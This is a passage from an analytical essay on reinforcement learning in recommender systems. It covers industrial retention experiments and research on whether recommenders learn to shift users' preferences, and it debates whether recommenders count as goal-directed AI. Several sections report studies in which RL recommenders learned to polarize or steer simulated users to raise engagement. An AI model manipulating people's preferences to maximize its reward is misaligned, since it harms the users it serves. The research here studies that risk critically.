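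Visits rose in both live tests. Wang and colleagues plotted these gains without stating their size in the text, and for the variety reward they used a proxy for long-term visiting. The homepage reward mainly affected people who had visited infrequently. It is less clear that variety brings people back, because a reward for variety encourages only part of the pattern seen in users who became frequent visitors. Those users watched more topics, but their interests also became more concentrated, and the share of topics they returned to repeatedly rose from 15 percent to 47 percent.

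Kuaishou trained on return visits directly. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, kept the company's models of immediate responses and used RL to set the weights in the value model. For each request, the policy chooses eight weights between 0 and 4 for predictions such as watch time, likes, follows and comments. The app then shows the six videos with the highest scores. The policy learns to minimize

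T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. They set γ to 0.95 per visit, so a gap 20 visits later still counts for 36 percent of an immediate one. The training objective also included watch time and interactions, partly because return times alone gave too little feedback.

In a live test that ran for more than 100 days, people opened the app 0.45 percent more often than under the old method, which searched for good weights by trial and error. Daily active users rose by 0.2 percent, next-day retention by 0.053 percent and seven-day retention by 0.063 percent. For someone who opens the app five times a day, 0.45 percent is about eight more visits a year. Some of the gain may come from adapting the weights to each user rather than from the retention reward, and the live test did not separate the two.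 But in a simulation, a version that counted future visits did better than one that counted only the next visit.

A later Kuaishou system rewards the long-run value of a viewer's relationship with a particular creator. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a test on 20 percent of short-video users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. The paper describes a retention gain of this size as millions of additional active users, which is hard to believe, since 0.021 percent of 4.8 billion people is only about one million.

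Spotify's reported gain is much larger. Maystre and colleagues estimate how likely a listener is to try a podcast, how that first listen changes the listener's relationship with the show, and how much listening will follow. In one A/B test, using these estimates to recommend podcasts raised listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 percent over 60 days among affected users, but from a small base. If recommendations accounted for 5 percent of someone's listening, an 81 percent rise would add about 4 percent to the total. A larger test found significant improvements across the whole app, but they were not 81 percent.

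Some companies pursue return visits by adding new predictions to an ordinary ranking model, without planning a sequence of recommendations. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest model trained to predict whether people would return to items they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited items rose by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. This shows that people returned to saved items more often, but not necessarily to Pinterest itself. Another Pinterest project, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), relies on "successful sessions", a measure of visits with meaningful activity. The measure correlates with weekly use, but the correlation alone can't show that more such sessions make people return.

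### What reinforcement learning does in generative recommenders

Generative recommenders such as Kuaishou's OneRec also use RL, but usually to make the model more likely to propose items that a ranking model scores highly. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that OneRec and a similar system, OxygenREC, therefore learn to match the ranking model's scores instead of optimizing long-term reward. OneRec-Think, a variant that reasons in text, uses RL mostly to better predict the next interaction. OneRec's gains in time spent are therefore not evidence that long-horizon training works.

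Matveev and colleagues built a music recommender that plans ahead, but only within a listening session. A track earns 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 for how much of it the person hears, with a discount factor of 0.9. On recorded data, their policy had a higher estimated reward per session than models trained to predict the next track. When the system also simulated a listener's future responses before choosing a track, more computation produced higher predicted returns. But those predictions came from a model of user responses, so they may partly reflect its errors, and the team did not test the system on live users.

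### Why long horizons are difficult

The feed is only one of many things that affect whether someone opens an app tomorrow. Cai and colleagues mention social events, weekends and how active the person already was. Maystre and colleagues compare the problem to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects lifetime health. Credit is also hard to assign. If someone discovers a podcast on Monday and is still listening two months later, the first recommendation may have mattered only because other parts of the app, run by different teams, kept showing the podcast.

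Each person also produces little data on return times. Someone who opens an app twice a day and watches 100 videos a day produces about 3,000 watch times a month but only 60 return times. Kuaishou reduces the noise by dividing each return time by a predicted one and capping the result, and it trains separate policies for very active and less active users. Spotify models only the listener's habit with the recommended podcast. In an illustrative experiment, this needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic RL method. Spotify's *Impatient Bandits* (2023) describes a method that learns from listening as it accumulates instead of waiting for the final outcome, and evaluates it on recorded podcast listening.

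Importance weights also add noise. An exact correction for a sequence multiplies the ratios for all its steps, so a ratio of 2 at each of ten steps gives a weight of 1,024, while a ratio of 0.5 gives about 0.001. One lucky session could then dominate training. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current step and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52 percent. Matveev and colleagues got better estimated rewards by keeping several ratios instead of one, again on recorded data.

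But the cap also limits how much a new policy can learn from videos the old one rarely showed. Companies could address this by showing more random videos, but Chen and colleagues feared that this would produce inappropriate recommendations, so they kept the most probable videos and sampled the rest from other likely candidates. Kuaishou's training gives less weight to examples that differ greatly from what the old policy would have done. These precautions protect users from bad feeds, but they probably also keep each system's recommendations close to what they were at the start.

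Short tests can also hide the benefits. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that companies often use short experiments to decide on changes meant to last. Kuaishou's gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, so a two-week test would have missed most of the effect.

### How much production traffic uses long-horizon training

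There seems to be no public figure for the share of recommendations that come from long-horizon training, but short-horizon prediction appears to be the norm. De Pasquale and colleagues describe RL methods as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Maystre and colleagues, who had deployed a long-term system, wrote that companies almost invariably train recommenders on short-term metrics. X's published code fits that description, since it applies fixed weights to predictions of how users will respond to each post.

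But there are large exceptions. Cai and colleagues report that Kuaishou fully launched its retention system, and Spotify's method supplies recommendations to hundreds of millions of people. YouTube made the top-K version of REINFORCE its production model for that retrieval system. A single percentage would mislead, though, because long-horizon training may control only part of a recommender. For every request Kuaishou's retention system handles, the long-horizon policy only decides how to weigh eight models of immediate responses. At YouTube, the REINFORCE system supplied only some of the candidates, and another model decided their order.

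Hand-set weights can also serve long-term goals. A company can test several values of the comment weight for three months each and keep the one that brings the most people back. Its models would predict only the next response, but the feed would still get better at bringing people back with each round of testing.

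## Would such a system learn to change what people want?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media algorithms already learn to change what people want. He claimed that changing people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict is a better way to get clicks than showing them things they like. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he partly blamed these algorithms for a resurgence of fascism. In a passage quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell concedes that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but points out that they directly influence billions of people. He later repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*.

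Russell's argument depends on an incentive, a capability and evidence. A recommender has an incentive to change a user's tastes if doing so gets more engagement over time than serving the tastes the user already has. It has the capability if its training is good enough to find a way to change them. Showing that deployed recommenders have done this requires evidence about real people. Researchers have shown that the incentive exists in mathematical models and that some algorithms act on it in simulations, but almost none of this work involves real users.

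A recommender gains only from users who reliably click, so predictability is also not quite the right target. Someone who never clicks is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to the recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study induced preference shifts, which are changes in what a user wants caused by the recommender's own choices. They suggest two reasons why some tastes could be worth more than others. The service may have more content for them, or people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

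### A two-state example

Take a user with varied tastes who clicks on half of what the feed shows. The recommender also has a steering item, such as a provocative political video, which this user clicks only 30 percent of the time. Each showing has a 50 percent chance of giving the user a narrow taste for such videos, and a user with the narrow taste clicks 80 percent of the time from then on. If g is the discount factor, leaving the user alone is worth

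0.5 + 0.5g + 0.5g² + … = 0.5 ÷ (1 − g)

If the recommender shows the steering item until it works, the value V satisfies

V = 0.3 + g × [0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − g) + 0.5 × V]

The 0.3 is the immediate chance of a click. After that, half the time the user has the narrow taste, worth 0.8 ÷ (1 − g), and half the time the recommender is back where it started. Solving for V gives

V = (0.3 + 0.4g ÷ (1 − g)) ÷ (1 − 0.5g)

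The two options are worth the same when g is 4/7, or about 0.57, and steering is worth more above that. At g = 0.9, steering is worth about 7.1 clicks and leaving the user alone 5.0. The two early RL recommenders with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 would fall on opposite sides of this threshold. The recommender can find the better option without any theory of the user's mind, using only data showing that clicks rise some time after it shows the steering item.

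A 50 percent chance of changing someone's taste with one video is far too high to be realistic. With a lower chance p, the threshold becomes 2 ÷ (2 + 3p). The last column of the table gives 1 ÷ (1 − g), which is roughly how many items ahead a recommender looks when its discount factor is g.

| Chance that one showing changes the user's taste | Discount factor above which steering pays | Items ahead |
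|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.571 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.930 | 14 |
| 1% | 0.985 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 0.9985 | 668 |

For someone who watches 100 videos a day, 668 items is about a week of viewing. So even if tastes are hard to move, a recommender that looks a week or more ahead could have an incentive to move them, provided the new tastes last.

If the new taste fades, the incentive to steer can disappear. When one showing in 100 changes the user's taste, the recommender needs 100 showings on average and loses 0.2 clicks on each, or 20 in total. The narrow taste then adds 0.3 clicks per item, so it has to last about 67 items to make up the loss. If it usually fades sooner, steering isn't worthwhile at any discount factor.

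### An algorithm that learned to polarize simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for a recommender that manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. They call tampering learnable if recommendations can affect the user's hidden opinions and changing those opinions raises the expected reward later. A trained policy exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

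They then tested whether a simple RL algorithm would exploit it. In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Users differ in how likely they are to click on posts from each source. A "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, so in their model a left-wing user who sees right-wing posts becomes more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to 75 percent.

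The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. For left-wing users, it learned a three-phase policy. In roughly the first quarter of the session it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which these users had become keener on. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it used the same strategy on users whose click rates had not appeared in training. It did not use the strategy on the centrist user, because no source in the simulation could polarize that user.

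If a quarter of the 30 posts come from the opposing side, a strong left user clicks on 10 percent of those 7.5 posts instead of 40 percent, a loss of 2.25 clicks. By this rough calculation, the middle phase must raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40 to at least 55 percent to recover those clicks over the remaining 15 posts.

Polarizing users apparently added little reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had earned the most clicks, and it collected a similar total reward. They find this alarming because training repeatedly converged on polarizing users when a much less harmful policy would have done about as well. The result could equally mean that the incentive to polarize was weak and that even a small penalty would have removed it. The comparison is imperfect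 because the crude policy showed some opposing posts by chance and so got a little of the same benefit.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, users polarize because the researchers programmed them to. They say the simulation is highly abstract and shows little about how tampering would look on a real platform. They also chose a version of Q-learning that is proven to find the best policy given enough training. Industrial recommenders have no such guarantee and usually learn from logs of past recommendations, so they may never find a strategy that increases engagement only after a run of unpopular posts.

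### Drift without planning

Russell's argument applies less strongly to recommenders that only predict the next response. With a discount factor of 0, steering the user in the two-state example yields 0.3 clicks, while leaving the user alone yields 0.5. Short-horizon prediction still seems to be the norm, but a recommender can change people's tastes without any incentive to.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues studied how this could happen. They represent a user's interest in each item as a number. In their simulation, clicking on an item usually moves that number a small step one way, and ignoring it moves it the same distance the other way. An interest of 0 means a 50 percent chance of a click, 1 means 73 percent, and 4 means 98 percent. For items where clicks increase interest, a user who starts out slightly interested tends to click,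 becomes more interested and clicks more. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate when they move arbitrarily far from where they started.

They simulated one user, 100 items and 5,000 steps, with five items shown at each step, and compared five recommenders:

| Recommender | How it chooses | Speed of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Shows the items that clicks reinforce most | Fastest |
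| Oracle | Shows the items the user currently likes most, with perfect knowledge | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Balances items that have worked with less-tested ones, partly by chance | Third |
| Upper confidence bound | Also balances the two, but tries every new item first | Fourth |
| Random | Ignores the user's interests | Slowest |

With every recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. The oracle does no planning and only recommends what the user likes best at each moment, yet it drove interests to extremes faster than the less accurate recommenders that keep exploring. More accurate short-term prediction could therefore speed up this drift. Adding new items slowed it, and when the pool grew by five items per step, drift stopped with every recommender except the two oracles.

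These results follow largely from the assumed rule for how interests change. Under that rule, a person eventually develops extreme interest in or extreme dislike of every item shown often enough, even if the recommendations are random. Jiang and colleagues also show that in another model, where interest in an item tends to return to a fixed level, interests stay bounded whatever the recommender does. That model may better describe people who get bored of a song after hearing it 50 times. It is hard to tell from platform logs which model is right, because the logs record clicks and not interests.

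### How selection can favor steering that no model plans

Companies also retrain their models constantly, test many versions and keep the ones that do best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether this kind of selection can reward steering users even when each model optimizes only for immediate results. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behavior. For example, a news recommender's click predictions can become more accurate because the model improves or because its users become easier to predict.

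Krueger and colleagues say that a system has an incentive for a behavior when the behavior would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden when the training method doesn't lead the system to learn the behavior. To test when systems do learn such behaviors, they built a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should never cooperate, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

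They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly changes the training settings. With large populations, the copies often ended up cooperating. No copy planned ahead, but those that happened to cooperate got better rewards in later rounds, so selection kept them. Short-sighted training could also fail without selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0 settled into cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, because its current move was correlated with its previous one.

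The same happened to a lesser extent in a simulated news service. Showing an article to a type of user made those users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among models with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only above 60 percent accuracy, and below that it caused less. Krueger and colleagues concluded that only fairly strong predictors can take advantage of the incentive. As in the other simulations, the users were designed to change, so the experiment measures how much selection adds to that change.

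A/B testing is a similar kind of selection. Suppose a company compares two versions of its recommender over two weeks, and the only difference is that one happens to show each user the steering item once. One user in 100 permanently develops the narrow taste. At 100 videos a day, each user sees 1,400 during the test. The steering version loses 0.2 clicks on one of them and gains an average of 0.003 on each of the rest, for a net gain of about 4 clicks per user on top of 700, or 0.57 percent. Kuaishou reported a gain of about that size in time spent for OneRec. The company would probably launch the steering version, and it could not tell from the test whether the extra clicks came from better predictions or from changed tastes.

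Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation. An ordinary A/B test instead keeps each person in the same group throughout, so the version that changed them gets the credit. A longer test gives more credit for slow changes, but it also better measures what users really value.

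But selection can favor steering only if the versions differ in how much they steer people and the effect is large enough to stand out from noise. A company that chooses among a few hundred versions a year also explores far fewer strategies than an RL algorithm that tries millions of actions. If a feed fills up with extreme posts, that isn't evidence of selection for steering, because such posts may just get more clicks on the day they appear.

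### Predicting preference shifts and penalizing them

Carroll and colleagues proposed that companies estimate how a recommender would change users' preferences before deploying it. Their method trains a model on logs of what users saw and chose. The model estimates a user's current preferences from their history and uses them to predict which item the user will choose next from a set. Researchers can then simulate the same user with a new recommender by adding each predicted choice to the history and repeating the process.

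Carroll and colleagues judge whether a predicted shift is a problem by comparing it with shifts that they are willing to treat as safe. The baselines are the user's initial preferences and "natural" shifts, meaning how preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random. They score a recommender on how much the user engages and on how much the items would have been worth to the user's initial and natural preferences. The penalized version trains on the sum of all three scores, so a recommender scores lower if it serves only tastes that it created.

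They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences tend to move toward whatever is easiest to satisfy. They compared RL with a short-sighted recommender that maximizes only the next step:

| Measure | Short-sighted | RL | Short-sighted, penalized | RL, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
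| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, RL got the most engagement but drove nearly all users toward the same small range of tastes. Judged by their earlier tastes, the items these users chose were worth about nothing. The short-sighted recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift but reduced RL's engagement by 30 percent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Penalized RL also got 7.5 percent less engagement than the ordinary short-sighted recommender, so a company would give up the whole benefit of long-horizon training. The large improvement in the sum is less surprising than it looks, because the penalized recommenders were trained to improve it.

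These figures come from recommenders trained and scored on the simulated users' true preferences. A company could not see those preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with their learned model. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the score of the worst one. An unpenalized RL recommender trained inside the learned model got an estimated score of 7.17, when its true score was 3.36. A company that compared such estimates with a fixed safety threshold could therefore approve a system that did far more harm than expected.

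Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which the incentive to shift preferences would lead RL to do so, and they acknowledge that not all real settings are like this. Their method also depends on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. They reported in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence happens in practice.

### Whose preferences should count?

The penalty raises a difficult question about which preferences a system should serve when they change. Using the initial preferences means treating every change as suspicious. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone may develop an interest in politics on their own, and a recommender tied to an old model of that person would keep serving them badly. Random recommendations are not a neutral baseline either, since they also influence people and depend on what creators choose to post.

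Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem with an example about a man called Bob. At present he would hate to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one is worth −100. If the system shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each one at +100. If the system shows him ten in a row, the total depends on which Bob is the judge:

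| Whose preferences count | Value of ten conspiracy videos |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |

An RL recommender that adds up engagement is closest to the middle row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. If leaving Bob alone has a value of zero, influencing him brings the total to zero after two videos and makes it positive from the third. Carroll and colleagues also show that, under weak conditions, maximizing this total over a long enough horizon always creates incentives to influence people. A shorter horizon reduces some of these incentives but can introduce others.

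Judging by Bob's initial preferences avoids this outcome but can cause another problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

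We cannot tell which row of the table is right from the numbers alone. If the same numbers described piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to define the system's objective, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All eight had flaws: some encouraged objectionable influence, and others were so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change even though they have no theory that resolves such cases.

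### How hard are real preferences to move?

All of these models assume that recommendations can change what people want by a useful amount. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum questioned this in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post about Russell's claim. The contributor accepted that a sophisticated enough system would have this effect, but doubted that current ones do. They argued that making people more predictable is hard, so any benefit may disappear in noise or be tiny compared with the benefit of showing people what they already like. They also distinguished new information from new preferences. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel and they watch 20 more of its videos, the channel may suit tastes they already had.

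In the two-state example, both explanations would produce the same clicks. An experimenter could try to separate them by telling a control group about the channel and letting them watch a sample, while repeatedly recommending it in a second group's feed. If both groups later watched the channel equally often, discovery would be a good explanation. If the second group watched much more, that would be evidence that exposure had changed what they wanted, although it could also reflect habit.

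One commenter on the post noted that Facebook had experimented with deep RL to decide when to send notifications, using a method suited to planning ahead, and became more concerned as a result. This shows only that a company has used an algorithm that could act on the incentive, not that users' preferences changed or even that planning ahead improved the results.

Psychology offers some evidence that preferences can change, some more easily than others. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. They review research showing that people often come to like an option more after choosing it, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Values are more persistent, and surveys link changes in them to the conditions each generation grew up in. If this is right, a recommender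 could more easily create a taste for an unfamiliar kind of music than change a committed voter's politics. It might have the most influence on people who are undecided or young. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers.

Kanwal and Tran also argue that people form preferences partly by interacting with tools, institutions and other people. This makes the idea of a natural preference, untouched by any system, even harder to apply. Some kinds of influence are still less acceptable than others, and they propose asking whether people would endorse the change in their preferences on reflection and whether the system manipulated them into it.

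Users can also influence the recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who spend longer on tempting items than on the ones they value more. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for 10 minutes and a more rewarding one for 4. If the person always accepts the rewarding video, they have to refuse the tempting one more than 60 percent of the time before the recommender gets more viewing time by offering the rewarding one. Refusing means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only for people who care enough about their future recommendations. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon for how far ahead users must look, and that the algorithm effectively aligns less far-sighted users with its own objective. Giving users a way to signal disinterest that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, considerably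 shortens that horizon.

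## Are recommenders the most widely deployed goal-directed AI?

Even if recommenders change each person only slightly, they reach billions of people every day, and some AI safety researchers think this makes them a neglected problem. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), made this case to effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. They called the effort to raise clicks and time spent "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world". Together with later versions, their argument has five premises:

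1. Recommenders reach billions of people daily.
2. Companies optimize them against measured human behavior.
3. They improve as companies add computation and data.
4. Their objective differs from what users would endorse.
5. They get less safety attention than language models.

The conclusion is that recommenders are the most widely deployed goal-directed AI and deserve far more work.

There is fairly good evidence that recommenders optimize for engagement and get better at it. X's published weights score posts by the responses they are predicted to get, and ByteDance increased time spent in its app by about 1 percent by using a model 100 times larger. Engagement is rarely the only aim, as *Recommended Selves* (2026) notes, but adjustments such as varying the creators in a feed usually help long-term engagement too.

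Vendrov and Nixon take what users would endorse to be what they would want if they had more information and more time to think. Lerman calls the mismatch between predicted behavior and people's goals "functional misalignment" and traces political polarization and teenagers' mental health problems to it. This explains how harm could arise but does not show how much has occurred, and Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the mental health problems.

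*Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on governing AI's effects on culture, makes the strongest recent version of the argument. It claims that recommenders have already radicalized political discourse, shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions across whole societies. The only work it cites for this dates from 2014, two years before Twitter introduced its ranked feed and ByteDance launched TikTok, so that work cannot have measured the effects of either. Vendrov and Nixon had made a similar claim about addiction, relationships and radicalization. In 2021, after criticism from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

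They also said that their main argument did not depend on those harms. They expected work on recommenders to help with aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), because both problems involve learning human values from limited feedback. They estimated that solving recommender alignment would solve 1 to 10 percent of AGI alignment. Shah replied that anyone motivated by AGI alignment should work on it directly.

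### Do they get less safety attention?

Vendrov and Nixon guessed that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked full time on making recommenders serve users' values, out of thousands who worked on recommenders. More recently, *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first edition of the workshop, which tries to bring recommender and AI safety researchers together, had 14 submissions, about 40 people in the room and over 60 online. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, puts the charitable funder Open Philanthropy's spending on AI alignment research at $336 million. These figures measure different things, and one small workshop is weak evidence about a whole field.

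Researchers also disagree about how neglected the subject is. The study *AI alignment* concluded that scientists had largely neglected the effects of recommenders on society. But Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that researchers had "extensively theorized and studied" those effects. Their 20 or so contributors included employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. Both claims could be true if there is plenty of research on harms but little that changes how companies build the systems. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) similarly complains that researchers discuss fairness and user autonomy but rarely build them into designs or evaluations.

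*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), however, describes cases in which companies modified real recommenders to serve human values. Courts and regulators also give recommenders a great deal of attention, as Meta's settlement with the attorneys general shows. The comparison with language models is most convincing for stress testing. Chatbot developers employ red teams, people who try to provoke harmful behavior, and *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) calls for similar tests of recommenders.

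### How widely deployed are they?

Even Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent skeptic, accepts much of this premise. He wrote in *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* that recommendation algorithms are probably the type of AI that most shapes people's online experiences.

Search engines also serve billions of people, but they respond to queries, and Stray and colleagues note that search results tend to be much less personalized than recommendations. Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that recommendation drives more engagement than search, and that recommendation's share is growing. A search term tightly limits what the company can show, while a feed leaves the choice almost entirely to the company. Chatbots are like search in this respect, however many people use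 them and for however long, because they mostly respond to requests.

Advertising is a closer rival. Stray and colleagues point out that a service often uses separate recommenders for posts and for ads, with different objectives. Ad systems reach nearly everyone who uses an ad-funded feed and also run on websites without feeds, so they may reach more people than the systems that choose posts. This distinction doesn't matter if ad selection counts as a kind of recommendation, which is a reasonable view.

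Spam filters also use machine learning on a huge scale, but few people worry much about their goals. The claim that recommenders are the most widely deployed goal-directed AI therefore depends largely on how "goal-directed" is defined.

### Who holds the goal?

Shirali models a recommender as a system that maximizes engagement and may discount the future. This helps predict its behavior, but almost anything can be described this way. For example, a chronological feed "maximizes" recency. A more demanding test of goal-directedness is whether a system would find another way to reach an outcome if the usual way stopped working.

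Suppose an app update accidentally breaks autoplay, and viewing falls by 10 percent. The ranking model would overestimate viewing until the company retrained it on new data. It would then predict less viewing, and its accuracy would recover even though the viewing did not. Its training rewards correct predictions, whether the predicted number is high or low. *Recommended Selves* aptly calls such predictions "actuarial", since a mortality table is also judged by its accuracy and not by how many deaths it forecasts. The value model and the sorting step do favor high scores, but only among the candidates available for the present request.

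A policy trained over time comes closer. Kuaishou's retention policy learns to shorten the time between visits, so after the fault it might find different weights that recover some of the loss. But it can only choose eight numbers, so it cannot repair autoplay, send a notification or pay creators to make longer videos.

In the comments on the 2019 essay, one of its two writers argued that recommenders trained with RL can carry out complex, novel sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah doubted this and thought most RL systems were better described as repeating what had worked before, with possible exceptions such as the game-playing system AlphaZero. The published recommenders fit Shah's description better. YouTube's REINFORCE system learned from logs which videos tended to precede more viewing, and its designers kept it close to past recommendations. This could change as companies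 train larger models on longer horizons.

The company passes the test easily. Its staff would notice the drop in viewing, repair autoplay and perhaps try several other changes, keeping whichever did best in A/B tests. Their motive, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025), is that engagement serves the business interests of companies that sell advertising, and these companies reward product teams accordingly.

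Narayanan describes a case at Facebook in which the goal of increasing engagement lay with the company rather than the model. In early 2021 the company surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained models to recognize the difference. The first model that worked suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker version instead. A recommender with a better training target may not last long at a company that still judges it by visits.

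Companies' goals also differ. A Netflix engineer who commented on the essay said that Netflix's financial incentive is to sell subscriptions, so more viewing is valuable only if it keeps people paying. The engineer also asked how anyone would measure whether a recommender is aligned with its users, and said people would certainly prefer Netflix's and YouTube's choices to random ones. Another commenter was less sure, and had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led the commenter to spend more time there than they wanted.

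Having a goal for its recommender does not give a company precise control over the results. In 2018 Facebook introduced a value model called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favor posts from friends and family. It gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, and in 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but kept the comment weight high, which may still have rewarded divisive posts. Narayanan concludes that engineers have very little control over the effects of these systems.

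So the company and its models together are goal-directed, but most of the models are barely goal-directed on their own. Recommenders are the "most widely deployed goal-directed AI" only if "AI" includes the people who choose the weights and read the test results. This makes them a weaker precedent for an AI system that pursues goals by itself. The distinction makes little difference to someone scrolling through a feed, who sees the same selection whoever directs it.

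### Thirty bits of selection

A bit is one halving of the possibilities, so choosing one item from a billion takes

log₂ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 29.9 bits

Most of this narrowing happens early, so a recommender may be less powerful than it sounds, even though it repeats the process for every item in the feed. Narayanan says that retrieval cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates and need not be very accurate. If it leaves 500, it accounts for about 21 of the 30 bits, and the ranking model supplies at most 9.

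Much of the early selection is also easy, such as discarding videos in languages the user doesn't understand or about a town on the other side of the world. Someone who follows 300 accounts that have published 500 posts since yesterday has already narrowed the pool by the same 21 bits by choosing whom to follow, and a chronological feed could show those posts without predicting anything.

The larger problem is that these bits measure exposure rather than influence. Making 100 selections of 30 bits each in a day does not by itself give a feed any influence over a user's choice between two election candidates, even though that choice is only one bit. Measuring influence requires measuring outcomes. The published A/B tests do this for time spent, and the gains are mostly around 1 percent or less. For a person who uses an app for an hour a day, a 1 percent gain is 36 seconds a day, or less than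 four hours a year.

The full effect on viewing time, compared with having no recommender, must be much larger than 36 seconds. But it cannot be calculated from the bit count, because someone may watch a video in an unfamiliar language and a dull video in a familiar one for two seconds each, even if many bits separate them in the ranking.

### The skeptical case

Narayanan measures how well recommenders work by the engagement rate, the chance that a user engages with a recommended post. It is below 1 percent on most platforms and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. He attributes these low rates to people being "just not that predictable". Users tolerate the misses because a good interface lets them skip a post quickly, for example by swiping past a video.

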